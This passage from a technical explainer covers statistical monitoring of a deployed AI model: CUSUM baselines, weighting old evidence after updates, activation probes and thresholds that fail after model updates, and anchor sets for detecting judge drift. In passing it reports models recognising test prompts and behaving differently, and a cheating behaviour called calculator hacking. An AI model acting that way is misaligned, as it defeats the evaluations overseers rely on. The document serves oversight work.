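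Waiting doesn't help, because the difference between adjacent windows stays at 0.73 points however far the rate has risen. A CUSUM with this recent baseline has the same problem, because the present rate is only 0.37 points above the window's average, short of the 0.89 points needed to make the sum grow. Doubling the window would raise the difference to 2.8 standard errors at most, but the two windows would then cover 2,928 answers, during which the rate would rise from 2% to 4.9%.

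As the system drifts, its difference from a fixed baseline keeps growing. After 2,000 answers of drift, the latest 732 have an average rate of about 3.6%, which is 1.6 points, or about three standard errors, above a fixed baseline of 10,000 answers at 2%. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline and an average run length of 10,000 usually raises an alarm before the rate has doubled.

### How many answers does a baseline need?

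So far the fixed baseline has been accurate, but an overseer who wants to start quickly may have only 500 answers. At a rate of 2%, these contain ten violations on average, and the estimated rate has a standard error of 0.63 percentage points. Suppose the overseer sets up a CUSUM to detect a doubling of the estimated rate, with an intended ARL of 10,000. The true rate is 2%, but the baseline may contain a few violations too many or too few:

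| Violations in the baseline | Estimated rate | Actual ARL | Average delay after a rise to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.4% | about 1,600 answers | about 250 answers |
| 10 | 2.0% | about 10,000 answers | about 410 answers |
| 13 | 2.6% | about 75,000 answers | about 800 answers |

Errors at least this large occur about four times in ten. With seven violations, the CUSUM treats any rate above 2.02% as evidence of a rise, so the true rate is already roughly at that threshold. Even with a baseline of 10,000 answers, the ARL is uncertain. It is about 6,000 if the estimated rate is one standard error too low and about 16,000 if it is one standard error too high.

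Averaging over many possible baselines hides the problem, because each overseer has only one baseline and is affected by that baseline's error. The three ARLs in the table average almost 29,000, although more than a fifth of overseers would get a false alarm every 1,600 answers or sooner. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) point out in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* that correcting the threshold to bring this average back to its target produces even more short ARLs.

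Medical monitoring has the same difficulty. Jones and Steiner (2012), in *Assessing the effect of estimation error on risk-adjusted CUSUM chart performance*, drew 1,000 baselines from the records of 6,994 heart bypass patients. Each baseline contained about 50 deaths. The intended ARL was 1,000 patients, but the actual ARL ranged from 564 to 1,420. The calculation seems to let errors in the baseline affect only the threshold, not the patients' scores, which would explain why the range is narrower than in the table. At a violation rate of 2%, an overseer needs 2,500 answers for a baseline with 50 violations.

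Lee, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Parameter Estimation on Upper-sided Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts*, conclude that monitoring a low rate may require an unrealistically large baseline. They recommend a Bayesian estimate, which also works when the baseline contains no violations, and advise looking for a continuous measurement to monitor instead. For the assistant, that could be the judge's raw grade. *The Unconditional Performance of Control Charts for Zero-Inflated Processes with Estimated Parameters* (2024) studied data consisting mostly of zeros and found that the charts nearly always needed more than 1,000 baseline observations, and sometimes more than 5,000.

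An overseer who can't wait for more data can raise the threshold. Gandy and Kvaløy draw many artificial baselines from the real one, measure how far the threshold calculated from each is from the one needed for the intended ARL, and add enough of a margin to guarantee that ARL with a probability of, say, 90%. They find that this adds only a modest delay, but the added delay would be large for the assistant. If a baseline of 500 answers gives an estimate of 2%, a guarantee of roughly 90% has to allow for a true rate of 2.8%. The threshold would then rise from 4.0 to about 9.7, and the average delay in detecting a rise from 2% to 4% would increase from 410 answers to about 1,100.

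The other solution is to keep learning the baseline during monitoring. According to *CUSUM Average Run Length* (2019), "self-starting" CUSUMs, which do this from the first few observations, have exactly the intended average run length without a large initial sample. But updating the baseline brings back the problem of absorption. In *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) shows a self-starting CUSUM detecting a shift after ten observations, but its signal may then weaken as the estimates take in the changed data. In *Alternative parameter learning schemes for monitoring process stability*, Zago and Capizzi (2023) describe the choice between fixed and continually updated estimates as a trade-off between variance and bias. As a compromise, they update the baseline less often when a change looks likely.

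Automatic caution of this kind has limits. Capizzi and Masarotto (2020), in *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter learning*, delay each update until the new data look stable, and report much better detection than with raised thresholds alone. Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022), in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*, tested this rule with a baseline of 50 observations and a shift of half a standard deviation. With the recommended settings, more than 60% of charts that use one observation at a time updated their baselines with changed data before raising an alarm. Doubling the assistant's violation rate is a smaller shift, of only 0.14 standard deviations. Surprisingly, updating with changed data sometimes improved detection, presumably because a baseline of 50 observations is so imprecise that adding slightly changed data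 still helps.

### Moving the fixed baseline only after a review

An overseer who keeps both baselines can run one monitor against each. The recent baseline helps show whether behavior is changing now, and the fixed one shows how far it has moved from the behavior someone approved. If only the monitor with the fixed baseline raises an alarm, slow drift is a likely cause. A reviewer then reads some of the answers and decides whether the new behavior is acceptable. If it is, the overseer estimates a new fixed baseline from answers given since the change. If not, the overseer keeps the old one and has the fault corrected.

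The best evidence for the review comes from factory statistics. Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does (2019), in *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance*, simulated 100,000 charts for each of several situations. If the process never changed, a chart that started with only five samples and kept updating eventually performed as well as one that started with 2,000. They also simulated a process that often shifted by three standard deviations and stayed there until an alarm. The ARLs after the updating period were:

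| Chart | Someone traces each alarm and removes the bad data | Nobody can trace the cause |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 344 | 178 to 219 |
| Exponential average | 342 to 343 | 23 to 44 |

In these simulations, the reviewer always identifies the cause correctly and finds every bad sample. Reviewers of AI systems will do worse, especially when a change is gradual and has no clear beginning.

The review should first check whether the records are accurate. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, which tracked the health of newborn babies, gives this advice and stresses that an alarm does not necessarily mean worse performance. In the assistant's case, a typical alarm is based on about 15 violations. Reading these and 15 older ones for comparison, at two minutes each, takes an hour. With an ARL of 10,000 and 100 answers a day, false alarms would take about an hour to review every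 100 days. An overseer who monitors 50 such scores would have a false alarm to review every two days.

Software can direct reviewers to the cases that matter. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh one, and measuring the share of requests whose outcome differs between consecutive versions. Reviewers can then examine those requests, though a different outcome isn't a failure in itself and may be due to chance. If the assistant breaks its rule at random in 2% of answers to every request, two runs of the same version will disagree on about 3.9% of requests. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a drift detector for AI agents, asks users to mark its alerts as true or false, revises its reference examples accordingly, and tests the revised examples against the originals. It shows borderline alerts first, which its developers estimate reduces labeling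 work about tenfold, though they have not yet tested this with users.

Review works badly when legitimate change is fast. If an acceptable drift doubles the rate in 2,000 answers, the fixed baseline will usually need a review within 20 days. Each new baseline can then include at most about 2,000 answers before it is out of date, and the first few hundred are too few to give a reliable false-alarm rate. The overseer could tolerate more drift before each review, but would then also detect harmful drift later. Reviewer fatigue is another risk, since someone who has approved ten small changes will probably approve the eleventh. Ten acceptable steps can add up to a change that nobody would have approved at once, so the overseer should archive the first approved baseline and compare new behavior with it too.

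## After a known update, how much of the old evidence still counts?

When a developer announces an update, the overseer knows when the change happened but still has to decide what to do with the old version's record. Discarding it would leave the overseer's behavior model with almost no data, while keeping all of it would assume that the update changed nothing. Suppose the assistant's old version broke its rule in 20 of 1,000 answers, and the new version has done so in 4 of its first 50. An unchanged assistant would produce four or more violations in 50 answers only 1.8% of the time, so the update may well have raised the rate, but 50 answers are far too few to estimate by how much.

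### A weight between 0 and 1

The power prior, which J. G. Ibrahim and M.-H. Chen proposed in 2000, is a compromise between keeping the old record and discarding it. *From priors to performance* (2026) explains that the method discounts old data by raising their likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. When each answer is scored 0 or 1, this multiplies the old counts of violations and answers by that power, so the power acts as a weight. With a weight of 0.1, the old record counts as 2 violations in 100 answers. Adding the new answers gives 6 violations in 150, or 4.0%.

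| Weight of the old record | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 1.5% to 3.4% |
| 0.1 | 4.0% | 1.9% to 8.4% |
| 0 | 8.0% | 3.3% to 19% |

The intervals come from the usual Beta distribution. The power prior reduces the weight of the old version's record once and gives each new answer full weight, whereas a forgetting factor keeps shrinking the weight of every answer.

Statisticians have often just tried several weights to see how much the result changes. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the weight that best predicts the new data. For a single rate it is

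best weight = 1/(2N₀D₀ + 1)

where N₀ is the number of old answers and D₀ is the average evidence that each of them gives for the old rate over the new one, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. For a rise from 2% to 4%, D₀ is 0.0063. Multiplying the weight by N₀ gives the number of answers that the old record is worth, which can't exceed 1/(2D₀) however long the record is.

| Change in the rate | Best weight for 1,000 old answers | Best weight for 10,000 old answers | Most that any old record is worth |
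|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 2.5% | 0.48 | 0.083 | about 910 answers |
| 2% to 3% | 0.20 | 0.025 | about 260 answers |
| 2% to 4% | 0.073 | 0.0078 | about 79 answers |
| 2% to 8% | 0.014 | 0.0015 | about 15 answers |

For an overseer who reads 100 answers a day, the old record saves less than one day of reading if the update doubled the rate, but a long record saves about nine days if the update moved the rate by only half a percentage point.

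The formula is an approximation for large samples. Reznik compared it with exact calculations for rates between 20% and 50% and found the best weights within 11% of the predicted ones. It is probably rougher for the assistant, because 79 answers at a rate of 2% contain fewer than two violations on average. A different criterion gives a similar answer, though. If the overseer minimizes the squared error of the estimated rate, an old record is worth at most the variance of a new score divided by the square of the change in the rate. For a rise to 4%, that is 0.0384/0.0004, or 96 answers.

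Reznik also shows that the overseer needn't reduce the old record's weight as new answers arrive, because its share of the total shrinks anyway. This holds only if the new version stays constant. If it drifts, its own earlier answers need discounting too.

An order-of-magnitude estimate of D₀, which Reznik considers good enough, is too rough if the error makes the weight too large. By the paper's formula, a weight ten times too small typically halves the probability that the behavior model gives to the new answers as a whole, while a weight ten times too large divides it by about 28. An overseer in doubt should therefore choose the smaller weight.

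### Can the new answers choose the weight?

To use the formula, the overseer has to know the size of the change, which is what it wants to estimate. If it assumes the new rate is 8%, the weight is 0.014 and the combined estimate is 6.7%. If it assumes 4%, the weight is 0.073 and the combined estimate is 4.4%.

Earlier updates are a better guide, because an overseer who has monitored ten versions knows how much the rate usually changed from one to the next. Reznik suggests estimating D₀ from the spread among several old datasets. *ANPP* (2024) mentions a related method that derives a guide value for the weight from the variance between datasets. The overseer can also give each old version its own weight. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes a model that estimates these weights jointly, so that information about one dataset informs the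 estimates for the others.

Another approach treats the weight as unknown and estimates it from the new answers. Suppose the overseer considers every weight from 0 to 1 equally likely before the update. After 4 violations in 50 answers, the most likely weight is about 0.02, but the average is about 0.38, and the middle half of the probability runs from about 0.1 to 0.6. The range is this wide because 50 answers provide little information about the rate and even less about the weight. Averaging over all the weights gives an estimated violation rate of about 3.8%.

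More data don't entirely solve this problem. In *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) prove for a broad class of models that, as the data grow, a learned weight shrinks to zero if old and new data differ at all, but doesn't approach 1 even if they agree completely. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) makes the second point in its title. Reznik regards only the second result as a defect. When the data differ, the best weight should indeed shrink to zero as the old record grows, because the record is still worth the same number of answers.

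A mixture is easier to interpret. *From priors to performance* describes one that combines a distribution based on old data with a vague one, and updates the probability of each using the new data. Suppose the overseer gives a 50% probability to "the update changed nothing" and 50% to a new rate drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 24, whose mean is 4%. Four violations in 50 answers reduce the probability of no change to 21%. If the overseer instead treats every new rate as equally likely, it again expects too many violations, and the probability of no change only falls to 49%.

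When violations are rare, any learned weight is dangerous because a worse version can easily look unchanged at first. If the update doubled the rate to 4%, there is still a 40% chance that the first 50 answers contain at most one violation. One violation in 50 is exactly what the old record predicts on average. After that result, giving the old record full weight would produce an interval from 1.3% to 3.0%, which excludes the true rate of 4%. Fixing the weight at 0.1 would produce an interval from 0.7% to 5.7%, which includes it.

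The danger is greater for violations so rare that the old record contains none. Suppose none of 10,000 old answers and 50 new ones contains a lethal recommendation. If the old answers count at full weight, the upper end of the 95% interval for the violation rate is 0.037%. But if the update raised the true rate to 0.5%, there would still be a 78% chance of finding no violations in 50 new answers. For such violations, the overseer should choose a low weight for the old answers before seeing any new ones, based on how large an increase it must be able to detect.

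### When the new version is supposed to be better

Developers usually intend an update as an improvement, and engineers of safety-critical software have studied how much weight to give that intention. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider systems such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, and measure reliability by the probability that the system fails when it has to act.

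The method assumes that both versions work in the same environment, that the tests are independent and represent real use, and that the new version passes all of them. The assessor states the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one, along with whatever else is known about the old version. Many complete sets of beliefs fit these statements, and the method finds the one that gives the new version the highest expected failure probability, so the assessor doesn't have to invent details that the evidence can't support.

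Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case failure probability of the new version is 11%, because the remaining doubt allows for a version that always fails. Ten successful tests rule that out and reduce the worst case to 0.51%, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.104%. Further tests never bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor's stated beliefs allow the old version to fail once in 1,000 demands and the new version to be no better.

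A fuller description of the old version removes much of this limit. But Littlewood and colleagues prove that starting from the old version's distribution and updating it with the new tests is optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. In one of their examples, the old version's failure probability has a Beta distribution with a mean of 0.1%. After the new version passes 10,000 tests, this calculation gives it a failure probability of 0.0083%, while the worst case is 0.0138%.

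The reason is that "no worse" also allows for a partial improvement. If the old version was very unreliable, an equally unreliable new one would almost certainly have failed a test, but a somewhat better one could have passed them all and still fail later. The ordinary calculation gives too little probability to that case.

With less confidence in the improvement, old evidence may not reduce the testing needed at all. At 90% confidence, Littlewood and colleagues' method needs 100,000 successful tests to support a failure probability of 0.0114%, while a standard calculation that ignores the old version needs about 40,000. At complete confidence, their method supports 0.0026% with 100,000 tests, and the standard calculation needs 175,000 to support the same figure. The comparison is rough because the standard calculation gives a 99% confidence bound and theirs gives a worst-case average.

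*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) discusses what can justify confidence that an update has not made a system worse, such as fixing known faults, using better methods or adding an independent safety monitor. The remaining doubt should depend on how often similar changes have made similar systems worse. For example, if two of an assistant's last twenty updates raised its violation rate, 90% confidence would be a reasonable starting point. Fine-tuning deserves more doubt than an ordinary bug fix, since narrow training can change a model's behavior on unrelated questions.

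The international safety standard IEC 61508 is much stricter. It accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical, so old evidence counts for nothing after an update. Salako and colleagues think one could reasonably object to this, because small changes seldom ruin a system. But in their example based on self-driving cars, successful runs of the old version increase confidence in the new one only up to about 500 million runs, and further runs reduce it. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs don't exclude the possibility that the new version is inadequate precisely when the old one was excellent, so the method has to allow for it. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find this absurd, and advise an assessor who gets such a result to look for evidence that rules out this possibility.

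An overseer can use these methods only for severe violations, where even one failure would stop the release. An assistant that breaks its rule in 2% of answers won't pass 1,000 tests in a row.

### Monitors that read a model's internal activations

An update can also make an overseer's instruments obsolete. A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers and scores the prompt, for example on how harmful the request is. Running a probe takes less compute than running a second AI model, but a probe depends on how the activations are arranged in one version of the model. If an update rearranges them, the probe can fail even though the model behaves exactly as before.

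In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models and then applied them unchanged to updated versions. Their targets were harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe prompts among safe ones that resemble them. Duan measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

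The updates were mainly quantization and LoRA fine-tuning. Quantization stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, with fewer digits so that the model takes fewer resources to run. LoRA trains a small set of additional weights, which a developer can keep separate or merge into the model. QLoRA adds these weights to a quantized model.

| Update | Cases | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC fell below 0.70 |
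|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | none |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

These percentages are less precise than the number of cases suggests. Each case is one combination of model, probe, update, layer and random training sample, and the merged models are the same fine-tuned models in another form. The fine-tuning results therefore come from only four fine-tuned versions of each of two models. The difference between fine-tuning and quantization is still too large to be a result of how the cases are counted, and it appeared in both models.

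Large drops were also much more common for probes that detect personal information (57% of cases) than for probes that detect unsafe prompts (8%), even though some of the fine-tuning specifically trained the models to refuse. Retraining a behavior therefore doesn't necessarily make the related probe unreliable.

The information that the probes need usually survived the update. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. An old probe can often be saved with less work by running the same unlabeled prompts through both versions, fitting a mathematical map from the new activations to the old ones, and giving the probe the mapped activations. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this met Duan's lenient criterion of recovering at least half of the lost AUC. For personal information and harmful requests, the AUC returned almost exactly to its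 original level.

Another option is to build a probe that depends less on the model version. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each prompt by how far its activations lie from those of several hundred reference prompts. After an update, the overseer only has to run the reference prompts through the new version. These probes kept their accuracy better than standard ones, but they sometimes failed when moved to a different model, even when that model still contained the relevant information.

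### Why an accurate ranking can hide a failed threshold

A deployed probe needs a threshold above which it flags a prompt. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set this threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version. They studied 16 updates and tested two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases.

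In the worst case, the update turned Mistral-7B v0.1, a model trained only to continue text, into one that follows instructions. The share of harmless prompts the probe flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while its AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. The probe also caught 79% of harmful prompts, up from 40%, because it flagged more prompts overall. If 2% of all prompts are harmful, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful would fall from 44% to 10%.

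An update can also make a probe miss more harmful prompts. Between two later versions of the same model, the share caught fell from 74% to 37%, and the AUC again hardly moved. This failure is harder to notice, since an overseer who sees fewer flags may conclude that users are behaving better.

By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes was out of date. The two health checks disagree because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the false-positive rate depends on how many harmless prompts score above a fixed threshold. An update that adds the same amount to every score leaves the AUC unchanged but can raise the false-positive rate. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises that rate from 1% to 15%. The real updates also changed the spread of the scores. In about 90% of a set of 63 cases, the changes in mean and spread together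 predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5.

This doesn't explain why Duan found so many large drops in AUC and Shire and Kim found none. Part of the difference may come from how they chose layers. Shire and Kim used the best layer for each probe, while Duan used six fixed layers and required only that the original probe have an AUC of at least 0.75. At other layers in Shire and Kim's data, AUC fell by up to 0.106. The studies also used different models, data and training, and Shire and Kim don't explain why the results differ.

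Thresholds often failed, but not always. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases in the first group, which mostly compared basic models with their instruction-following versions. In the second group, which mostly compared successive instruction-following versions, it doubled in two of nine cases and fell by more than half in one. The groups also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

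Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 combinations of update and layer in the first group. They counted a case as damaged if the false-positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

| Check after the update | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Duan's AUC criteria | 2% | 100% |
| Rate estimated from the mean and spread of harmless scores | 92% | 90% |
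| Direct count of harmless prompts above the threshold | 94% | 89% |
| General test for any change in harmless scores | 97% | 54% |

Even the direct count is sometimes wrong, because only about ten of 1,000 stored harmless prompts lie above a 1% threshold, and chance easily changes that number by three or more.

The overseer can fix this by running the stored harmless prompts through the new version and setting a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine cases of the first group, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The overseer needs no new labels, because an update can't make a harmless prompt harmful. An overseer who has kept only the old scores can't do this, because the new threshold has to be based on new scores. The stored prompts also have to resemble those for which the overseer set the original threshold.

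Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the probe's ability to detect harm. After the update that raised the false-positive rate to 15.12%, the probe with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. On the second dataset, the share fell from 71% to 63%. Duan's repair can preserve the probe's ability to separate harmful from harmless prompts but leave the false-positive rate off target. Shire and Kim tried two ways of mapping new activations to old ones, and both preserved the AUC. However, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cases of the first group with one method, and in six of the nine with the other. An overseer who repairs a probe this way should therefore reset the threshold afterwards, then run stored harmful prompts through the new version to check how many the probe still catches.

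## Did the AI system change, or did its inputs or its judge?

Before acting on an alarm, an overseer has to find out whether the change was in the AI system, in its users' requests or in the judge. Otherwise the overseer could roll back an update when the assistant is working well and the judge has only become stricter, or blame the judge for a real decline and let the harm continue.

### Riskier questions, same assistant

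The assistant in the running example breaks its rule in 1% of ordinary conversations and 11% of medical ones. Suppose a flu epidemic triples the share of medical conversations:

| Type of conversation | Share before | Share after | Violation rate before | Violation rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 70% | 1% | 1% |
| Medical | 10% | 30% | 11% | 11% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 2% | 4% |

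A CUSUM detects this doubling as quickly as it would if the assistant had become worse. The extra violations are real, so the operator may want stronger safeguards for medical questions, but undoing the latest update wouldn't help.

The mix of requests an AI system receives can change substantially within days. In its June report on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) found that the share of personal conversations rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people also ask more medical questions. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The mix also changes over months. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%.

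The simplest remedy is to record the type of each request and keep a separate violation rate for each type. The overseer can then combine the new rates using the old shares:

rate at the old mix = 0.9 × ordinary rate + 0.1 × medical rate

During the epidemic, reweighting still gives 2%. With 1,000 answers, 300 of them medical, the standard error is 0.38 percentage points. The estimate is less precise when a risky type becomes rare. If only 1% of conversations were medical, a sample of 1,000 answers would include about ten medical ones, and the standard error would be 1.0 percentage point.

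The mix and the system can also change together. If the medical share doubles to 20% and the medical violation rate rises to 16%, the overall rate again goes from 2% to 4%. The new mix alone would have added 1 point and the new medical rate alone 0.5. The remaining 0.5 arises because the additional medical conversations are also more likely to contain a violation. One way to divide the total increase between the two causes is the Shapley value, which averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could have occurred. This assigns 1.25 points to the mix and 0.75 to the assistant. *ShapShift* (2026) uses Shapley values to attribute changes in a fixed model's average output to shifts in the shares of particular subgroups.

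Separate rates for each category can still mislead if the mix of questions within a category changes. Suppose half of the medical questions are about doses, and the assistant breaks its rule in 20% of those and 2% of the rest. If dose questions grow to three-quarters of the total, the medical rate rises from 11% to 15.5%, and the overseer wrongly concludes that the assistant has changed. The mix of users can matter too. In Anthropic's March data, people who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was still about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same task, so an influx of newcomers might lower the success rate for every type of task. Software can help find the right categories. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a test that first looks for any subgroup with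 a large decline and then checks whether changed inputs or changed outcomes explain it.

### What fixed test prompts miss

An overseer can send the assistant the same test prompts every week. If the violation rate on those prompts rises by more than chance would explain, a change in the mix of user requests can't be the reason.

However, a system can get worse without failing these tests. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding products in March and April 2026. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning. The second had a bug that made the model keep losing its earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for over an hour. The third was an instruction to write less, which passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop. The changes affected different users at different times, so together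 they looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic's internal tests did not reproduce it at first. None of the changes affected Anthropic's API, so an outside overseer who sent test prompts through it would have found nothing wrong.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) identify three weaknesses of test prompts: they may not cover everything users do, they often overrepresent difficult cases, and a model may recognize them as tests and behave differently. The researchers instead took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. When the frequency of a misbehavior later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where a comparison was possible, it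 was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4, its estimated rates were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change.

The same method can separate a changed system from changed inputs. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own period of use and from GPT-5.2's. Any difference between the two results comes from the conversations, because the model is the same. They also compared the result from GPT-5.4's own period with its real record, to measure how much the artificial setting distorts behavior. The setting caused most of the largest errors. For one form of cheating, which they call calculator hacking, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. Without errors from the setting, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about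 2.5.

Williams and colleagues also found that rates of misbehavior often varied more while one model was in use than they changed when the next model replaced it. Updates to the models' standing instructions explain some of this variation. An overseer therefore shouldn't blame a new model just because the rate changed in the month of its release.

### Judges change too

Reweighting and fixed test prompts both rely on the judge. If a new version of the judge begins to flag 2% of the assistant's harmless answers, the measured violation rate rises from 2% to about 4% for every mix of requests, even though the assistant has not changed.

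Replacing a judge often changes the scores even when the work being graded hasn't changed. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. The average grade changed in all five. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, it fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 and rose by 125 between two versions of Amazon's Nova Lite. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 could mistake the drop in grades for a large decline in its students' writing.

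To detect such changes, an overseer needs an anchor set, which consists of fixed items with fixed human labels that the current judge regularly scores again. For the assistant, each item would be an old question together with the old answer. A fixed test prompt is different, because the assistant answers it anew each time. An update to the assistant can't alter an answer it gave last year, so only a change in the judge can systematically change the scores on the anchors. In the ideal case, the overseer can identify the cause from which measurements change:

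| What changed | Rate at a fixed mix | Rate on fixed test prompts | Judge's scores on anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of requests | Same | Same | Same |
| AI system | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Judge | Changes | Changes | Changes |

A few anchors, meaning items that both versions of the judge score, are enough to detect a large change. In Sunkavalli's data, comparing the two versions' grades on 20 essays detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, a drop of 19 points, needed about 100 essays. The comparison requires no human labels, but they are still needed to decide which judge is closer to the truth. It does require the old judge's scores, which the overseer should save in advance because that judge may become unavailable, as one of Sunkavalli's did in the middle of the study.

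### A second monitor for the judge

In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li turns the anchor set into a continuous monitor. The main monitor looks for a decline in the system's scores. After every few items, the judge also scores one randomly chosen anchor, and a second monitor tracks the gap between its score and the human label. With both on a scale from 0 to 1, the rescaled gap is

g = (judge's score − human label + 1)/2

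Before monitoring starts, Li calculates the average of g over all anchors, g₀. The second monitor is an e-process, a running bet whose balance is unlikely ever to grow large if nothing has changed. Each new gap multiplies the balance by

1 + λ(g₀ − g) for the bet that the judge has become harsher
1 + λ(g − g₀) for the bet that it has become more lenient

where λ is the size of the stake, chosen from earlier gaps. A judge that has always been too generous causes no alarm, because the bets concern only changes from g₀. Li runs both bets for each quality that the judge scores. With five qualities and a 10% limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, the monitor raises an alarm when any of the ten balances has grown a hundredfold.

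A changed judge also distorts the main monitor, which may raise its alarm first. Li's rule therefore waits for W more items (the guard window) before attributing a main alarm to the system. The verdict is that the judge changed if the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the main one or within the guard window after it, and that the system changed if the window passes without an anchor alarm. When both have changed, the rule normally attributes the alarm to the judge, so the overseer has to recalibrate the judge and then check the system again.

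### How well did the anchors work?

Li tested this on two public collections of 1,498 human-rated items each. HelpSteer2 contains answers from AI assistants, rated on five qualities, and TL;DR contains summaries, rated on four. For each situation, Li ran 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items, with any change at item 300. An inexpensive judge scored every item, and a stronger one scored 30% of them. The stronger judge also scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item. This cost about 64% as much as having the stronger judge score everything.

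In the first test, Li replaced the strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. The rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 50 of the 60 TL;DR streams, and never attributed it to the system. The median delay was 498 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR, or roughly 100 anchor scores. With 50 anchors and one score every 20 items, the monitor detected the change in only 4 of 60 streams on each dataset.

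This test could hardly have led the rule to blame the system, because the main monitor reacts only to falling scores and the new judge was more generous. Li therefore also gave the original judge stricter instructions, telling it to choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered most averages by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR. Out of 120 streams on each dataset, half of which also contained a real decline in the system, the rule wrongly blamed the system alone in the following numbers:

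| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 | 5 |
| 150 items | 18 | 1 |
| 300 items | 10 | 0 |

The larger change was easier to attribute because the anchor monitor detected it sooner, after a median of 205 items instead of 370. Waiting longer also helps, but it delays the verdict when the system is at fault. An overseer who reads 100 answers a day needs three days to read 300 items.

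With too few anchors, the overseer may get a wrong verdict instead of no verdict. In another test, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by about 0.25 and used a guard window of 50. With 200 anchors and an anchor scored every five items, the rule gave the wrong verdict, that the system had changed, in none of 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 5 of 60 TL;DR streams. With 50 anchors and an anchor scored every 20 items, those counts rose to 48 and 58, and the main monitor raised its alarm about 300 items before the anchor monitor did. An overseer who samples more answers to make the main monitor faster therefore has to score anchors more often too.

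The 60 streams for each situation reuse the same items and stored scores. They show how reliably the method detects these particular changes, but Li tested only two real changes in a judge. The first was a switch to a different type of model rather than a routine update.

### Three detectors on the same anchor scores

Li also gave the anchor scores to two older detectors. The rolling z-test repeats an ordinary 5% significance test on recent scores after every observation. For the Page-Hinkley detector, Li set the threshold on 60 separate unchanged streams to limit false alarms to 10%. The table lists the results for HelpSteer2 first and TL;DR second.

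| Detector | False alarms on unchanged streams | Streams in which it caught the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% |
| Page-Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% |

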